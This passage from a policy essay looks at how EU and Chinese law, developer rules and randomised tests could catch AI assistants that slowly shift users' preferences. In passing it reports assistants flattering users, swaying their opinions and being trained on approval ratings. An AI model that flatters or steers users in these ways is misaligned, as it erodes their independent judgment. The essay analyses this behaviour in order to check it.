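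There is better evidence that structured use helps people learn. Ul Alam cites work by Makransky and colleagues (2025), in which students did better on assessments with a chatbot that prompted them to connect ideas and explain their reasoning than with traditional teaching. He also cites Hong and colleagues (2025), who found larger gains in critical thinking when students left routine writing tasks to AI and concentrated on analysis and revision. Neither result shows that a trained user would resist an assistant's influence on what they want.

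### Which co-regulation principles can be tested

Gutoreva and colleagues scatter their recommendations for co-regulation between people and AI through their paper, and these differ greatly in how definite they are.

| Recommendation | What an experiment could vary | Specific enough to test? |
|---|---|---|
| Show where claims come from | Sources shown or hidden | Yes |
| Communicate uncertainty | Doubt expressed or left out | Yes |
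| Let users compare sources | One summary or several sources | Yes |
| Prompt users to verify when stakes are high | Prompt or no prompt | Yes, once someone defines high stakes |
| Let users see what the AI is attending to | A display of its focus, or none | Only if the display is accurate |
| Give people and AI complementary roles under mutual constraint | Nothing definite | No |

The testable recommendations are mostly familiar interface measures, and they would make just as much sense if the person and the AI were separate systems. Evidence that source links help people, for example, would therefore not support the claim that the person and the AI form one cognitive system.

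A fairer test of co-regulation would use an assistant that adapts its checks to the user. Gutoreva and colleagues point to health programmes that estimate a person's state from moment to moment and offer support when the person is receptive. An assistant could similarly prompt Ruth to verify its advice when she seemed to have stopped reading it, while a second group received the same number of prompts at random times. If people caught more errors with the adaptive prompts, the mutual adjustment would have helped beyond the effect of prompting alone. The assistant would have to monitor its users closely to time the prompts, and the same information would help a system designed to persuade them.

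### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids companies to sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
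- People consequently take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a regulator need not show that anyone meant to distort a decision. Under the Act's preamble, the provider need not intend the harm, and a technique can fall under the ban even if people are aware of it but cannot resist it. The biased writing assistants showed a similar effect when they shifted opinions despite a warning. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission also accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended, for instance through training on human feedback.

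Even so, the conditions together exclude most of the influence described so far. If Ruth's assistant hid the laboratory vacancies and she was glad to have stayed in teaching, it would be hard to show significant harm. The analysts' agents made honest arguments, which are not obviously manipulative. Alice's case comes closest to meeting the conditions, because her new diet may damage her health. But she would probably testify for the company, and a regulator would still have to prove that soothing her was a manipulative technique that impaired her judgment.

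Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applications. Providers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

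The EU AI Act is right to name automation bias, but awareness of a bias is a weak defence against it. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. In most cases, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An independent second judgment is a real check, as long as the two people don't consult the same AI assistant.

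Article 14 also protects people from decisions that others make with AI. It would apply to the recruiter who screens Ruth's application but probably not to the assistant she used to choose where to apply. A chatbot that discusses diets or family quarrels is usually not a high-risk system.

### China's rules on human-like services

China has gone further on emotional influence with its Interim Measures for human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily reported in *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship or emotional support.

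Article 8, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), forbids providers to pander to users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. It also forbids them to use psychological manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' rights and interests. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

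The Measures also require providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, remind them again if they show signs of excessive dependence, and stop promptly when they ask to leave. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must show a message reminding the user to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this reminder as being for users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's full translation it applies to everyone. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

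A ban on excessive pandering addresses sycophancy much more directly than the European rule does, and it recognizes damage to relationships as a harm. But the clause combines pandering, dependence and damage, and the damage may be subtle. For example, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' three-week trial found a slight loss of social satisfaction, which a regulator would struggle to classify as damage to anyone's relationships. The two-hour reminder would also come too late in most of the experiments described earlier, where people's choices or priorities often changed within about an hour.

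The scope of the Measures leaves a larger gap, because work assistants, question-answering services and educational tools fall outside it if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Ruth's assistant would be exempt when it ranks vacancies but might be covered when it consoles her about her head teacher, even though it is the same system and the consolation may affect how she reads the ranking. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), an article on more precise regulation of these services, that the Measures need clearer definitions and don't settle who counts as a provider. They would also consider users' mental condition when deciding who is vulnerable, instead of relying on a single criterion.

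Fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, serious violations carry fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000 by Latham & Watkins' conversion, and up to twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. For a large company, the power to suspend a service matters far more. Providers must also send the authorities a safety assessment before launch and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how it handles users in crisis, but the listed items don't include changes in users' preferences.

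### What developers promise

The large American developers have their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, forbids an assistant to steer users towards its own agenda, including by omitting or selectively emphasising relevant facts. It also tells models not to flatter users. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic limits Claude to legitimate means of influence, such as evidence and sound argument, and asks it to protect users' independent thinking. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection.

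The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a danger threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its comparable framework in April 2025, leaving it to the company's rules on model behaviour and use. A threshold for severe misuse can trigger strong safeguards, but it does little to address an ordinary assistant that slowly changes its own users. Rules of conduct cover every conversation, though it is less clear what follows if a model breaks them.

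The analysts' trial shows that AI systems can have a lot of influence while following such rules. Its agents ran on Claude and swayed most choices by honest argument, which Anthropic's document permits. OpenAI's rule against selective emphasis addresses the problem more directly, although the agents' bias in that trial came from the researchers' instructions, not from any agenda of the model's own. Anthropic's standard for reliance has the same problem as Alice's approval of her assistant.

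Outsiders can read these documents and send the models test messages, as Sturgeon and colleagues did for HumanAgencyBench. But outsiders can't see which rewards a company used in training or follow users through months of private conversation. The public learned that OpenAI had rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings only because the company explained itself after users complained. Sharma and colleagues could study real conversations with Claude because Anthropic had the data.

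Lopez-Lopez and colleagues think researchers should plan for companies that don't cooperate. They call for schemes that let users donate their conversations without giving up their privacy, and for laws that require companies to report serious anomalies, such as a system that encourages harmful behaviour. However, people who donate their conversations may differ from those who don't. Companies would also have to recognise an anomaly before they could report it, and contented users wouldn't appear anomalous.

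### Shifts that nobody reports

The European and Chinese rules both apply to harm, and both depend heavily on someone noticing it. If a user's thinking changes gradually, in a way that nobody planned and the user welcomes, regulators have no complaint, no obvious trick and often no measurable loss to act on. User ratings won't reveal the change either, since people often approve of conversations that distort their beliefs.

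Suppose an assistant moves its users' preference for salary over free time by 0.02 points a week on a seven-point scale. No tester would find that in a single conversation, but after a year the shift would be 1.04 points. A rule could require large services to look for such shifts by randomly giving some users a version with a different manner or objective and asking both groups the same questions at intervals. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × σ² ÷ δ² people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of δ at the 5 per cent significance level, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. If σ is 1.5, each group needs about 33 people to detect the year's shift, and about 3,600 to detect the 0.1 points that build up in five weeks.

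A service with 100,000 monthly users, the size at which China already requires a safety assessment, could easily run such a test. The test works less well if the influence is uneven. If only 2 per cent of users shifted by 1.04 points, the average difference would be about 0.02 points. Each group would then need about 83,000 people to detect it, unless the company could identify the vulnerable users beforehand.

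The comparison version would also influence its users, so the test could show that two designs lead people to want different things, but not whether either design left their preferences unchanged. A regulator would then have to decide whether the difference mattered. Some companies would object that a law against changes users welcome would forbid good teaching, and they would be right if the law banned every measured difference. A duty to measure and publish the differences is easier to defend, because Ruth could then learn, before choosing an assistant, that people who use it for a year come to care less about their evenings.
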